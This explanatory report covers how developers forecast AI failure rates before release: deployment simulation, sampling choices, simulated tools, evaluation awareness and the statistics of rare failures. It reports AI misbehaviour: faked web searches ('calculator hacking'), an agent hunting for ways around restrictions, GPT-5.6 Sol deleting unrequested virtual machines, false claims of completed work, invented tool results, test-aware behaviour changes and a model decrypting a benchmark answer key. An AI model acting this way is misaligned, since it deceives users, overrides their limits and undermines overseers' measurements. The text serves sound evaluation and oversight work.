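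The search for new kinds of failure works because a new model can make new mistakes on old prompts. GPT-5.1 showed a new behaviour that OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which the model used its browser tool to do arithmetic while acting as though it had searched the web. Williams and colleagues later ran their automated audit on a simulated deployment of GPT-5.1 and concluded that the audit would have found this behaviour before release. They call this evidence limited because it concerns one fairly common behaviour that they already knew about.

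Freezing the graders prevents the developer from changing what counts as a failure after seeing the real rate. For GPT-5.4, OpenAI predicted that 99.9534% of replies would comply with its harassment policy, or about 47 violations per 100,000. OpenAI said this figure was for the mix of conversations people had been having with GPT-5.2. It also expected fewer violations in the real product, where other safeguards operate alongside the model. Williams and colleagues later measured 63 violations per 100,000 in production.

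### Whose conversations the sample includes

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

| Model in use | Dates sampled | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August to 11 November 2025 | about 200,000 |
| GPT-5.1 | 12 November to 9 December 2025 | about 200,000 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 to 31 January 2026 | about 200,000 |
| GPT-5.4 | 12 to 26 March 2026 | about 700,000 |

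The researchers made their forecast from the 200,000 GPT-5.2 conversations and checked it against GPT-5.4's own traffic, which makes up more than half of these conversations. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) says that, at this scale, the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

All the conversations took place in ChatGPT, with models that reason before they answer, and came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers left out OpenAI employees, business customers on ChatGPT Enterprise, and Temporary Chats, which ChatGPT doesn't keep in a user's history. They also left out OpenAI's coding agent Codex and the API, which other companies use to build the models into their products. They excluded conversations with attached files because their software couldn't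 process them.

The missing use probably differs from the rest. People may choose a Temporary Chat, or refuse to share their data, because they want to discuss something sensitive. When someone attaches a contract and asks for a summary, the model may misstate what the contract says, which can't happen in a conversation without a document. Companies that use the API write their own system prompts, which can change the model's behaviour. Williams and colleagues accept that their estimates best represent the traffic that remains after filtering.

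A larger sample of the same traffic would not show how often the model fails in the uses that traffic leaves out. Suppose the sample covers 60% of a model's use and shows 60 failures per 100,000 replies. The overall rate is also 60 per 100,000 if the other 40% fails at the same rate, but 156 if it fails five times as often.

The sampled conversations also differ slightly from the originals, because OpenAI automatically removes identifying information before using them. In the simulation, GPT-5.5 appeared to state made-up facts more often than GPT-5.4. OpenAI suspects that removing this information produced some false alarms, perhaps more for one model than for the other.

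### How far back to sample

A developer also has to decide how many weeks or months of traffic to draw from. A long window covers more kinds of use and averages out seasonal changes. For example, students may ask for less homework help during the holidays. A short, recent window is closer to what people are asking now.

When a kind of use is growing steadily, its share of a sample of past traffic is about what its share of traffic was at the midpoint of the sampling period. If legal questions now make up 10% of traffic and have grown by 1 percentage point a month, they will make up about 7% of a sample from the last six months and 9.5% of a sample from the last month. Both samples will understate the share of legal questions even more by the time the new model is in use.

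Williams and colleagues chose long windows, using GPT-5.2's traffic from December and January to predict GPT-5.4's failure rates from 12 to 26 March. Their sample therefore included the end-of-year holidays, and its newest conversations were nearly six weeks old by 12 March.

They later compared how much failure rates changed from week to week under one model with how much the rates changed between models. For the typical kind of failure, the weekly changes were larger, but the largest changes came with a change of model. Taken at face value, this means that the choice of weeks can affect a forecast as much as the choice of model does, except for the failures that change most.

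There are two reasons for caution. OpenAI updated system prompts and other settings while each model was in use, so the users were not the only thing that changed. Counts of rare failures also vary by chance. If the 200,000 conversations with GPT-5.2 were spread evenly over its window, there would be about 27,000 a week. A failure that occurs 10 times per 100,000 replies would then appear two or three times in a typical week, and could easily appear once in one week and four times in the next without any change in the underlying rate.

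Williams and colleagues conclude that sampling only the most recent traffic may improve their forecasts. That is practical for ChatGPT, which can supply hundreds of thousands of conversations in two weeks. A small company might need months to collect enough, and a seasonal business, such as tax advice, may learn more from the same weeks of the previous year than from the most recent month.

### Public conversations as a substitute

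Outside researchers can't normally sample a company's traffic, because the conversations are private. The closest public substitute that Williams and colleagues tested is WildChat, a collection of about a million conversations. WildChat's creators gathered them between April 2023 and May 2024 by offering free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to have their chats published (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*).

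These conversations are a poor match for how people use ChatGPT in 2026. They are two to three years old, and people who know that strangers will read their chats may avoid sensitive subjects. In the sample that Sheahan and Carroll drew, about two-thirds of the conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were just a single greeting.

Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply to 100,000 randomly chosen WildChat conversations. They compared the failure rates with those in each model's real traffic, and measured the error by dividing the larger rate by the smaller. The mean error was 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent production data. If a WildChat forecast of 10 failures per 100,000 were off by a factor of 2.44, the real rate would be about 4 or about 24 per 100,000.

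WildChat was less useful for comparing models. It correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The difference is too large to be explained by chance, but an auditor who relied on WildChat would still pick the wrong model in more than a third of comparisons.

The forecasts may be more accurate on size than on direction because the kinds of failure differ so much in frequency. Sheahan and Carroll, who added two more OpenAI models, found rates that ranged over four orders of magnitude. A forecast that is wrong by a factor of three can still distinguish a failure that occurs once in 500 replies from one that occurs once in 50,000, but not two models whose rates differ by a third. Some forecasts were much worse than average, and Sheahan and Carroll had to allow for errors of up to a factor of 11 to cover 95% of them.

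The old conversations could still reveal a new failure. When GPT-5.1 answered WildChat prompts, which people had written to much older models, calculator hacking appeared at about the rate seen in real use.

Predictions from WildChat were least accurate for six kinds of failure that Sheahan and Carroll associate with agents, such as lying about tools or claiming to work in the background. They report errors about 37 times as large for these six as for the other kinds. That figure is hard to reconcile with the average error of 3.6 they report for a group of eight kinds that includes all six. The general finding is still plausible, because WildChat consists mostly of short chats that give a model little reason to use tools.

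An outside auditor can best use the method as a rough check on a company's claims. If a company reports 5 failures per 100,000 replies, a WildChat test result of 8 gives the auditor no reason to object, but a result of 100 is good grounds to ask for an explanation. The auditor will usually have to grade replies without seeing the model's private reasoning, which makes some kinds of deception harder to recognise. When Williams and colleagues hid that reasoning from their grader, the mean error for misaligned behaviour rose from 2.5 to 3.1, though the increase was not statistically significant.

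A public set of prompts also lets anyone give the same test to models from competing companies. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 judge the replies. For the 11 models that also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates test conversations, the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs in the same order. This agreement doesn't show that either method predicts failure rates in use for other companies' models, because Sheahan and Carroll could check their forecasts only against OpenAI's traffic. WildChat may suit OpenAI's models unusually well, since its users were talking to earlier versions of them.

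### Uses that old traffic doesn't contain

When a new model can do things that its predecessor couldn't, people will start asking for them. No sample of old conversations will contain those requests, so their share p_Y(h) in the forecast formula is zero. A developer can give more weight to kinds of requests that are too rare in the sample, but reweighting can't correct for kinds that are missing from it.

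A small amount of new use can make a forecast inaccurate. If a new model fails on 0.1% of familiar requests and 2% of a new kind of task, and the new tasks grow to 5% of its use, the overall failure rate will be 0.195%. A developer who simulated the deployment from old traffic would have predicted 0.1%.

Long autonomous tasks are the clearest recent example. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model built to work on its own for very long periods. When OpenAI allowed limited internal use, the model failed in ways that the existing tests had missed. Earlier models usually stopped and went back to the user when they ran into a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. In some cases each action looked acceptable by itself, but the sequence led to a result that nobody would have approved.

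OpenAI's account concerns its tests in general rather than a trial of deployment simulation, but it points to a weakness in using old prefixes. If an older model gave up after ten minutes, its records contain no prefix in which an agent has already been trying for five hours. Given the same request, the new model might reach a situation that the sample doesn't include. Regenerating one reply at a time could also miss a failure that only becomes visible over many steps.

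OpenAI paused access to the model and turned the failures it had seen into new tests. It reports that improving the model's results on these tests led to safer behaviour in use. Because the company built these tests from past failures, they can show whether a fix works but not how often the model will fail. OpenAI also concluded that tests should match the mix and length of real tasks, which requires some record of people using the new model.

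A limited release can provide a record of how people use a new model. To test GPT-5.5 as a coding agent, OpenAI took prefixes from its employees' work with both GPT-5.4 and a nearly finished version of GPT-5.5, so the sample could include tasks that people gave only to the new model. GPT-5.5 misbehaved slightly more often than GPT-5.4 in several categories, but almost always in minor ways. In September 2026, OpenAI reported a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

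These samples include long tasks, but OpenAI employees set all of them. OpenAI treats the GPT-5.5 result mainly as evidence about internal use, because outside customers use the model differently. To learn how often an agent will fail at a month of bookkeeping, a company will need to run a trial with bookkeepers.

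## Reproducing tools, system state and the absence of test cues

A trial with bookkeepers would supply realistic requests, but it could still give the wrong failure rate if the model answered them under conditions that differ from those in use. Suppose a bookkeeper asks an agent to match March's invoices to the bank statement. In use, the connection to the bank sometimes drops. If every connection works in the test, the testers won't learn whether the agent invents a transaction when it can't reach the bank.

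The reference class therefore includes the model's tools, the files and accounts it can reach, its system prompt and how long it may reason. In its safety report on GPT-5.6, OpenAI says that one version, GPT-5.6 Sol, sometimes went beyond what users intended, and that this could be more pronounced when the system prompt stressed persistence. If a company tells its agent never to give up, a test with a neutral system prompt would probably underestimate the agent's failure rate.

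### Environment error and prefix error

In deployment simulation, a new model answers conversations from an old model's traffic. The forecast can be wrong because the conversations are out of date or because the simulated environment differs from the real product. To separate these two sources of error for GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues simulated it on GPT-5.2's conversations and again on its own, then compared both results with its failure rate in use.

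| Error | Rates compared | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Environment error | 5.4 → 5.4 and GPT-5.4 in use | The environment |
| Prefix error | 5.4 → 5.2 and 5.4 → 5.4 | The conversations |
| Full error | 5.4 → 5.2 and GPT-5.4 in use | Both |

The full error is the product of the other two, as long as each ratio keeps its direction:

forecast / rate in use = [rate(5.4 → 5.2) / rate(5.4 → 5.4)] × [rate(5.4 → 5.4) / rate in use]

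Suppose the forecast is 10 failures per 100,000 replies, the simulation on GPT-5.4's own conversations gives 20, and the rate in use is 40. Each step is off by a factor of two, so the forecast is too low by a factor of four. If the rate in use were 10, the two errors would cancel and the forecast would match it exactly.

For GPT-5.4, most of the largest errors came from the simulated environment. Williams and colleagues calculate that with a perfect simulation, the worst of their 20 forecasts would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. OpenAI calls this good news because it expects simulations to be easier to improve than forecasts of what users will type. That seems reasonable when one GPT-5 model replaces another. The researchers warn that their results don't show the method would still work after a sudden change in what a model can do.

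A developer can't measure a new model's environment error before release, because the calculation requires the rate in use. It can measure the current model's error and assume the new model's will be similar. OpenAI did this before releasing GPT-5.6, by simulating GPT-5.5 on GPT-5.5's own conversations. The median environment error was a factor of 1.5. Chance could explain some of the gaps between simulation and use, but not several others.

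The developer can also compare simulations of the old and new models. If the simulation picks up only half of each model's failures, it might show 50 per 100,000 for the old model and 35 for the new one when the real rates are 100 and 70. It would still show the correct 30% fall. OpenAI used this kind of comparison to predict that GPT-5.6 Sol would misrepresent its work as complete about 30% less often than GPT-5.5. The comparison fails if the simulation distorts the two models' rates by different factors, which could happen if the new model uses its tools differently.

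### The calculator-hacking forecast

The largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned calculator hacking, the fake web searches that first appeared with GPT-5.1. For example, if a user asks for the monthly payment on a loan, the model might type the calculation into the browser and present the result as something it had looked up. The answer may be correct, but the user gets a false account of where it came from. In its safety report on GPT-5.4, OpenAI groups this with deceptive behaviour under the name "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations".

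This forecast was about 21 times too low. It was 1.7 per 100,000 replies, and the rate in use was 35.2. GPT-5.2's rate in use had been 11.0, so a developer who ignored the simulation and assumed the rate would stay the same would have been off by a factor of only 3.2.

The forecast of 1.7 per 100,000 came from about 200,000 conversations, in which the grader found roughly three cases. At the real rate, it would have found about 70, a gap too large to be chance. The change in conversations can't explain most of the gap either. If prefix error was at most a factor of about 2.5 for any kind of failure, the environment must account for a factor of at least 8 here.

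Williams and colleagues suspect that their environment errors arose mainly because they ran the model with different software from ChatGPT's. They have since fixed this. The forecast of 1.7 already came from a simulation they had made more realistic after GPT-5.4's release but before looking at the results from use.

The same environment gave a much more accurate forecast for another failure that involves tools. Williams and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would misstate or invent tool results in 198 of every 100,000 replies. The rate in use was 207, so the forecast was close even though GPT-5.2's rate had been only 65. However, two errors may have cancelled in that forecast, and a developer can't conclude from one accurate forecast about tools that the next will be accurate.

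This also makes a forecast of zero hard to interpret. OpenAI found no calculator hacking when it simulated GPT-5.6 Sol. The behaviour may have disappeared, or the simulation may have missed it, as an earlier version missed most of it in GPT-5.4. A stronger check would be to show that the current simulation finds calculator hacking at about the right rate in a model known to do it.

### Simulating tools for coding agents

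Coding agents are harder to simulate than chatbots because a single task can involve hundreds of tool calls that read or change files and other systems. By the time a developer tests a new model, the files have changed and the servers may have too. Recreating their earlier state exactly is often impractical, and letting an untested model work on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict.

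In an incident inside OpenAI, a user authorised GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three virtual machines (simulated computers that run on a server). The model couldn't find them under the names given, so it picked three others without asking, stopped the programs running on them and removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that some unsaved work might have been lost.

Williams and colleagues avoid this by having another language model simulate the tools. When the agent issues a command, the simulator writes the response that the real system would plausibly have given. They tested the method on about 120,000 runs of OpenAI's coding agent Codex by OpenAI employees, using only runs for which they had the full state of the code. The researchers gave the simulator four aids.

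| Aid | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| The original run | The simulator can repeat the old response when the new agent issues the same command, and adapt it when the command is similar |
| The code as it stood at the time, in an isolated container | The simulator can run commands that don't need a network and return the real output |
| A database of past tool calls and responses | The simulator can see what a given tool's responses usually look like |
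| Read-only access to network services | The simulator can look up information without changing anything |

The original run also preserves faults such as a service that was briefly down. This matters because, according to Williams and colleagues, unexpected tool failures often lead models to misbehave. The original run is less useful when the new agent acts very differently, since there may be no similar command to copy from.

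To measure realism, the researchers showed a judge based on GPT-5.4 the start of a task and two continuations, one real and one simulated, in random order, and asked it to pick the real one. The judge mistook the simulated version for the real one in 11.6% of comparisons without the aids and in 49.5% with all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

These percentages are easier to interpret with a simple model of the judge. Suppose it is certain about a share s of the pairs, always correctly, and guesses on the rest. The simulated version then wins in

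(1 − s) / 2

of the comparisons. A win rate of 11.6% means that the judge spotted about 77% of the simulated runs, and 49.5% means that it spotted about 1%.

A better judge might spot more simulated runs. OpenAI later repeated the comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol as both the agent and the judge. The judge chose the simulated run over the real one 42% of the time, which corresponds to spotting about 16% of simulated runs. The agent had also changed, so the drop from 49.5% can't be attributed to the judge alone.

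Simulated runs can also look real and still give the wrong failure rate. If simulated services break down half as often as real ones, the agent will face too few breakdowns, even though each run may look convincing. Comparing simulated failure rates with real ones is a more direct check. When the researchers simulated GPT-5.4 on its own coding tasks, its rates of misbehaviour were, in OpenAI's words, "just about, within error bars" of the real ones. The simulation also predicted more actions that users would strongly object to from GPT-5.6 Sol than from GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw an increase of similar size when it monitored the model's internal use.

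### How a recognisable test breaks the inference

An environment can reproduce every tool correctly and still give the model signs that it is being tested. If the model then behaves differently, the test measures a different reference class from the one the developer cares about. The measured failure rate is

a × r_test + (1 − a) × r_use

where a is the share of cases that the model takes for tests, r_test is its failure rate on those cases, and r_use is its failure rate on the rest.

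Suppose a model fails on 0.1% of the inputs it classifies as tests and 1% of all others. If it correctly classifies 99% of the developer's tests, its failure rate in testing will be 0.109%. If it misclassifies 5% of real requests as tests, its failure rate in use will be 0.955%, nearly nine times as high.

The problem disappears if r_test and r_use are equal, however easily the model recognises tests. A developer therefore needs to know how often the model recognises a test and whether recognising it changes the model's behaviour.

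*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) separates two ways a model's behaviour may depend on test cues. The dependence is incidental if the model has overfitted to features that tests happen to share, and strategic if the model uses the cues to pursue different objectives in different settings. A model that has learned to answer exam-style questions especially carefully would be an example of incidental dependence. Strategic dependence is more worrying, because a model that always behaves well and one that does so only when it sees test cues would give the same results on any test that contains those cues. Any feature that is more common in tests than in use can serve as a cue, even if it doesn't identify a test with certainty.

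### Measuring evaluation awareness

Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 on real conversations, simulated conversations and traditional tests. The traditional tests included coding tasks, mathematics problems and scenarios designed to elicit scheming or cheating.

First, they gave each complete conversation to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether it came from a test or from real use. This detector labelled as tests 98.9% to 100% of the runs in each group of traditional tests, but only 5.38% of the real conversations and 5.1% of the simulated ones. Its reasoning suggested that it relied mostly on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. The real conversations it mislabelled came mostly from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

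The detector shows that the cues are there, but not that the model noticed them while answering. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out this limitation for any method that asks a model directly. Williams and colleagues therefore also searched the reasoning that GPT-5.2 wrote before each answer. They counted statements that it was being tested for alignment. They also counted reasoning about oversight, such as how a grader will score the answer, which *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) calls metagaming.

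| Measure | Traditional tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Detector labels the conversation a test | 98.9% to 100% | 5.38% |
| Model's reasoning mentions an alignment test | 1.2% to 26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
| Model's reasoning contains metagaming | 0.84% to 76.0% | 0.12% |

On all three measures, the rate in simulated conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real ones. This is good evidence that simulations contain far fewer test cues than traditional tests do. It is weaker evidence that a model can't tell a simulation from real use, because a detector can label 5% of each as tests and still tell them apart better when it has to choose between the two. In OpenAI's later comparison of coding runs, GPT-5.6 Sol picked out the real run 58% of the time.

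The middle row of the table also shows that the model rarely mentioned being tested. Even in the group of alignment tests where it did so most often, nearly three-quarters of the replies didn't mention it. In those replies, the model may not have noticed the test, or it may have noticed without writing it down.

In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) looked for signs that six open-weight models recognized tests without saying so. They trained a probe, a simple formula applied to a model's internal activity, to separate test prompts from ordinary conversations. With the best layer of each model, the probe rated a random test prompt as more test-like than a random conversation over 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But a language model that judged the replies found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of them. Prompts that the probe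 rated as most test-like were hardly more likely than others to produce a reply that mentioned a test.

The low rate of stated awareness depends partly on the scoring scale. When the judge instead scored replies from two of the models, both in the Olmo family, on a scale of 0 to 100, 57% to 67% of the replies scored above zero, most of them near 100. A developer who uses such a judge should check a sample of its decisions by hand before relying on either result.

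### Whether awareness changes behaviour

Several experiments suggest that recognising a test makes models behave better. According to Heidari and colleagues, a 2025 study by Schoen and colleagues found that reasoning about being evaluated made models take covert actions less often. In a 2026 study by Aranguri and Bloom, such reasoning made the model Kimi K2.5 refuse more often on FORTRESS, a safety benchmark. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk on the website of the research group FAR.AI, describes an experiment from Anthropic's safety report on Claude Sonnet 4.5. When Anthropic suppressed internal features associated with fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned being tested less often and misbehaved more.

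Other results point to a smaller effect. Heidari and colleagues report that Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff compared replies with and without stated awareness of being tested, and also inserted such statements into models' reasoning. They found that the statements had only a limited effect on how open-weight models behaved on benchmarks. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites 2025 work by Abdelnabi and Salem, who found that the size and even the direction of the effect varied between models.

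Some of the disagreement may arise because researchers count different thoughts as awareness. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* separates reasoning that the user is testing the model's ability to follow instructions from reasoning that the user is testing its boundaries. On FORTRESS, Qwen3-32B complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often in the first case. A developer who counted both as evaluation awareness could find a small average effect even if each kind had a large one.

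Awareness of being tested can also affect a model's behaviour without appearing in its reasoning. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes a model that researchers trained to add type hints, a kind of optional label, to its Python code only during tests. The model sometimes added them without mentioning a test. This shows that unstated awareness can change behaviour, at least in a model trained to act differently during tests. In a study by Deckenbach and colleagues, training models on documents about how evaluations are designed made them score as safer, again without any stated awareness.

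Recognising a test can also lower the measured failure rate by helping the model cheat. Heidari and colleagues cite a report on BrowseComp, a benchmark of difficult web searches. On 2 of its 1,266 problems, Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answer key, and it tried and failed to do so another 16 times. A developer who marks only the final answers would count both problems as successes, though two problems hardly affect the overall score.

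The experiments don't show how much evaluation awareness distorts the failure rate of a real product. Correlations between awareness and refusal are hard to interpret, because a blatantly harmful request may both look like a test and give the model a good reason to refuse. Changing a model's internal activity avoids this problem but can have side effects. When Heidari and colleagues changed Qwen3-32B's activity strongly enough, it sometimes returned empty replies. OpenAI's simulated conversations may contain fewer test cues than its Challenging Prompts, but they are also more representative of ordinary use, so either difference could explain their better forecasts.

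A developer can test for the effect in its own model by running the same requests with and without a suspected cue. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* suggests starting with the plausibility of the task, which affected awareness in its experiments, and with system prompt instructions about the model's own thinking, whose removal eliminated awareness even in capable models. If the failure rate rises when the developer removes such a cue, the original test underestimated it. If the rate stays the same, the developer has ruled out an effect of that cue, within the precision of the test, but cues it hasn't tested could still have an effect.

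## How many tests a given failure rate requires

Even with representative prompts and a realistic environment, the failure rate in a test will differ somewhat from the rate in use, because the developer has tested only a sample. To work out how large the difference may be, statisticians usually assume that every test has the same probability r of failing and that the tests are independent, so that knowing one result doesn't help to predict another. Under this binomial model, the probability of exactly k failures in n tests is

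n! / (k! × (n − k)!) × r^k × (1 − r)^(n − k)

If the developer draws each request at random from the same traffic, r is the overall failure rate, even if some requests are riskier than others.

### No failures in 10,000 tests

For zero failures, the formula reduces to (1 − r)^n. An assistant that fails on 0.01% of requests will get through 10,000 tests without a failure about 37% of the time. At a failure rate of 0.03% it will do so 5% of the time, and at 0.1% about once in 22,000 attempts. A developer who sees no failures can't conclude that the rate is zero, but can rule out rates that would have made a clean result very unlikely. The usual cut-off is 5%:

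(1 − r)^n = 0.05, which gives r ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the rule of three. No failures in 10,000 tests gives an upper 95% bound of 0.03%, and a bound of 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 clean tests.

Drug regulators use the same rule. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* dates its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975 and notes that regulators also apply it to side effects discovered only after a drug goes on sale. If none of 3,000 trial patients had such a side effect, the rule gives a frequency of up to 1 in 1,000, even if the effect is far rarer. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly a trial looked for harm before relying on a count of zero, which is good advice for AI tests too.

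A company that accepts a system only if it passes every test will reject many good systems. Suppose the company wants an upper bound of 0.1% on the failure rate, and the assistant's true failure rate is 0.03%.

| Failures allowed | Tests needed for a bound of 0.1% | Chance that this assistant passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 41% |
| 1 | 4,700 | 58% |
| 2 | 6,300 | 71% |
| 5 | 10,500 | 90% |

The company has to choose a row before testing. If it starts with the first row and moves down whenever the assistant fails, it gives a bad assistant several chances to pass, and the 95% no longer holds.

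Measuring a failure rate takes many more tests than showing that it is low. With k failures, the 95% margin of error is roughly 1.96/√k of the estimated rate, so a developer needs about 96 failures to know the rate to within 20%. At 10 failures per 100,000 tests, that means nearly a million tests. At the rates that Williams and colleagues report, their sample of about 700,000 replies from GPT-5.4's real use would contain about 444 cases of harassment and 26 cases of disallowed self-harm content. The margins of error would be about 9% for harassment and 38% for self-harm content.

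### Exact and Jeffreys intervals

The textbook interval for a proportion is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 × √(rate × (1 − rate)/n). It assumes that the observed rate varies around the true one in a bell curve, which is a poor approximation when failures are rare. With no failures, the interval runs from 0 to 0, as if the developer were certain. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show this happening on a real 20-question benchmark. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the bell curve for large samples.)

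More tests don't always make an interval of this kind more reliable. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated how often a nominal 95% interval contains a true rate of 0.5%. It does so 94.5% of the time with 591 tests, but only 79.2% of the time with 592. The drop occurs because a single failure in 592 tests, which happens about 15% of the time, gives an interval ending at 0.4997%, just below the true rate.

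The exact interval, also called Clopper–Pearson, avoids this. Its upper 95% bound is the failure rate at which a tester would see k or fewer failures only 5% of the time. For k = 0, this gives the rule of three. Whatever the true rate is, the bound is at or above it in at least 95% of repeated tests, and usually in more, so the bound tends to be higher than necessary.

The Jeffreys interval adds half a failure and half a success to the observed counts. After k failures in n tests, the developer's beliefs about the failure rate follow a beta distribution with parameters k + ½ and n − k + ½, and the upper 95% bound is the 95th percentile of that distribution.

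| Failures in 10,000 tests | Exact upper bound | Jeffreys upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.030% | 0.019% |
| 1 | 0.047% | 0.039% |
| 5 | 0.105% | 0.098% |
| 10 | 0.170% | 0.163% |

Statisticians often prefer the Jeffreys interval or the similar Wilson interval. Brown and colleagues recommend either for samples of up to 40. In simulations with 15 to 100 tests, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) found that both contained the true rate about 95% of the time on average. The bootstrap, which resamples the observed results, contained it only 69% of the time with 15 tests. Bowyer and colleagues consider the exact interval too wide. But in their main simulations the true success rate was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, so very few of their simulated models failed as rarely as a released assistant does.

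The choice of bound matters more when failures are rare. Brown and colleagues note that the Jeffreys and Wilson intervals can miss the true rate too often when that rate is very close to zero. If an assistant's true failure rate is 0.02%, it passes all 10,000 tests about 13.5% of the time, and the Jeffreys bound is then 0.019%, which is too low. A company that has promised to keep its failure rate below a limit should therefore use the exact bound.

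The Jeffreys method suits forecasts and comparisons, where consistently overestimating the failure rate would also mislead. Williams and colleagues use its average, (k + ½)/(n + 1), for k failures in n replies. If they saw no failures in 200,000 replies, they would forecast 0.25 per 100,000 instead of zero. They measure errors as ratios, so a forecast of zero would be infinitely wrong if even one failure occurred.

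### Tests that are not independent

Replies in the same conversation often fail together, so 40,000 replies from 2,000 conversations are worth fewer than 40,000 independent tests. The standard correction divides the number of tests by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of replies per conversation and ρ is the correlation between two replies in the same conversation. If failures are rare and ρ is 0.2, a reply has about a 20% chance of failing when another reply in its conversation has failed. With 20 replies per conversation, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8, so the 40,000 replies are worth about 8,300 independent ones. The developer needs more conversations rather than longer ones, because 2,000 conversations with this correlation can never be worth more than 2,000/0.2 = 10,000 independent replies, however long they are.

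If none of the 40,000 replies fails, the rule of three gives a bound of 0.0075% when the developer ignores the correlation and 0.036% when it uses the corrected number. The second figure is only a rough guide because the design effect measures how much an average varies, not the probability of seeing no failures. A beta-binomial model, which lets each conversation have its own failure rate, gives about 0.020% for the same correlation. Both methods need a value for ρ, which can't be estimated from a test without failures, so the developer has to use a value from an earlier model. A more cautious developer can count whole conversations. If none of the 2,000 conversations contains a failure, the bound is 0.15%, which also holds for the failure rate per reply, however strongly replies within a conversation are correlated.

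Developers sometimes publish too little data for anyone to make this correction. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives an example from Anthropic's report on its model Claude 2. Anthropic sampled five answers to each of 328 harmful prompts and reported that on four prompts (1.2%) the model gave at least one answer worse than a standard refusal. The share of all answers that were this bad could be anywhere from 0.24%, if each of the four prompts produced one, to 1.2%, if each produced five.

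### When grading errors outnumber failures

When failures are rare, a grader that catches 90% of real failures (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 0.1% of good replies is right about 99.9% of the time, but it can still be useless for counting those failures.

| Real failures per 100,000 replies | Failures caught | False alarms | Rate reported by the grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
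| 5 | 4.5 | 100 | 104.5 |
| 10 | 9 | 100 | 109 |
| 20 | 18 | 100 | 118 |

At a true rate of 10 per 100,000, the developer would report about 109 per 100,000, and over 90% of the flags would be false. If a new model failed half as often, the reported rate would fall by only about 4%.

If the developer knows the grader's error rates, it can work backwards to the true rate with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

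true rate = (reported rate − false alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false alarm rate)

Here the formula gives (0.00109 − 0.001)/(0.9 − 0.001), or 10 per 100,000. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language-model graders. The paper estimates the graders' error rates from a sample of answers that people have also labelled (a calibration set) and adds a confidence interval.

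When failures are rare, the correction requires a very precise estimate of the false alarm rate. If the developer in the example believed that rate was 0.09% instead of 0.1%, it would calculate 21 failures per 100,000, and if it believed the rate was 0.11%, it would calculate a negative failure rate. Estimating the false alarm rate to within 0.01 percentage points would require people to label about 380,000 good replies.

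Real calibration sets are much smaller. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether two comments on a scientific paper were similar, after checking it on 164 pairs. The model then judged 65,704 pairs. In the check, it wrongly labeled 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs as similar, which is compatible with a false alarm rate from about 0.7% to 9%. The paper carried this uncertainty through to its results. A check of this size may be adequate for measuring something common, but it would not help in counting failures that occur once in 10,000 replies.

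The correction also becomes unstable when the grader barely distinguishes failures from good answers, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out. If the grader flags 60% of failures and 50% of good answers, the formula divides by 0.1, which multiplies any error in the reported rate by ten. A developer who reuses an old calibration set also has to assume the grader makes errors at the same rate on a new model's answers, which may be wrong if the new model fails in unfamiliar ways.

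*Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of agents that handle customers' transactions, argues that when a grader reports a failure rate of zero, this places no limit on the true rate without independent human labels. That is correct if nobody knows the grader's sensitivity, the share of failures it catches. If measurements put the sensitivity at 20%, the rule of three still applies once the number of tests is divided by five, so no flags in 10,000 replies gives an upper bound of 0.15% instead of 0.03%.

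When failures are rare, having people check the flagged replies usually takes less work than correcting for false alarms with a formula. In the example, the reviewers would read 109 of the 100,000 replies and find about 9 real failures. The developer would then need to allow only for the failures the grader missed.

The low rates in OpenAI's study also limit how many false alarms its graders can have raised. If a grader flagged 3.7 cases of disallowed self-harm content per 100,000 replies, it wrongly flagged at most 3.7 per 100,000 in that sample, though it may have missed many real cases.

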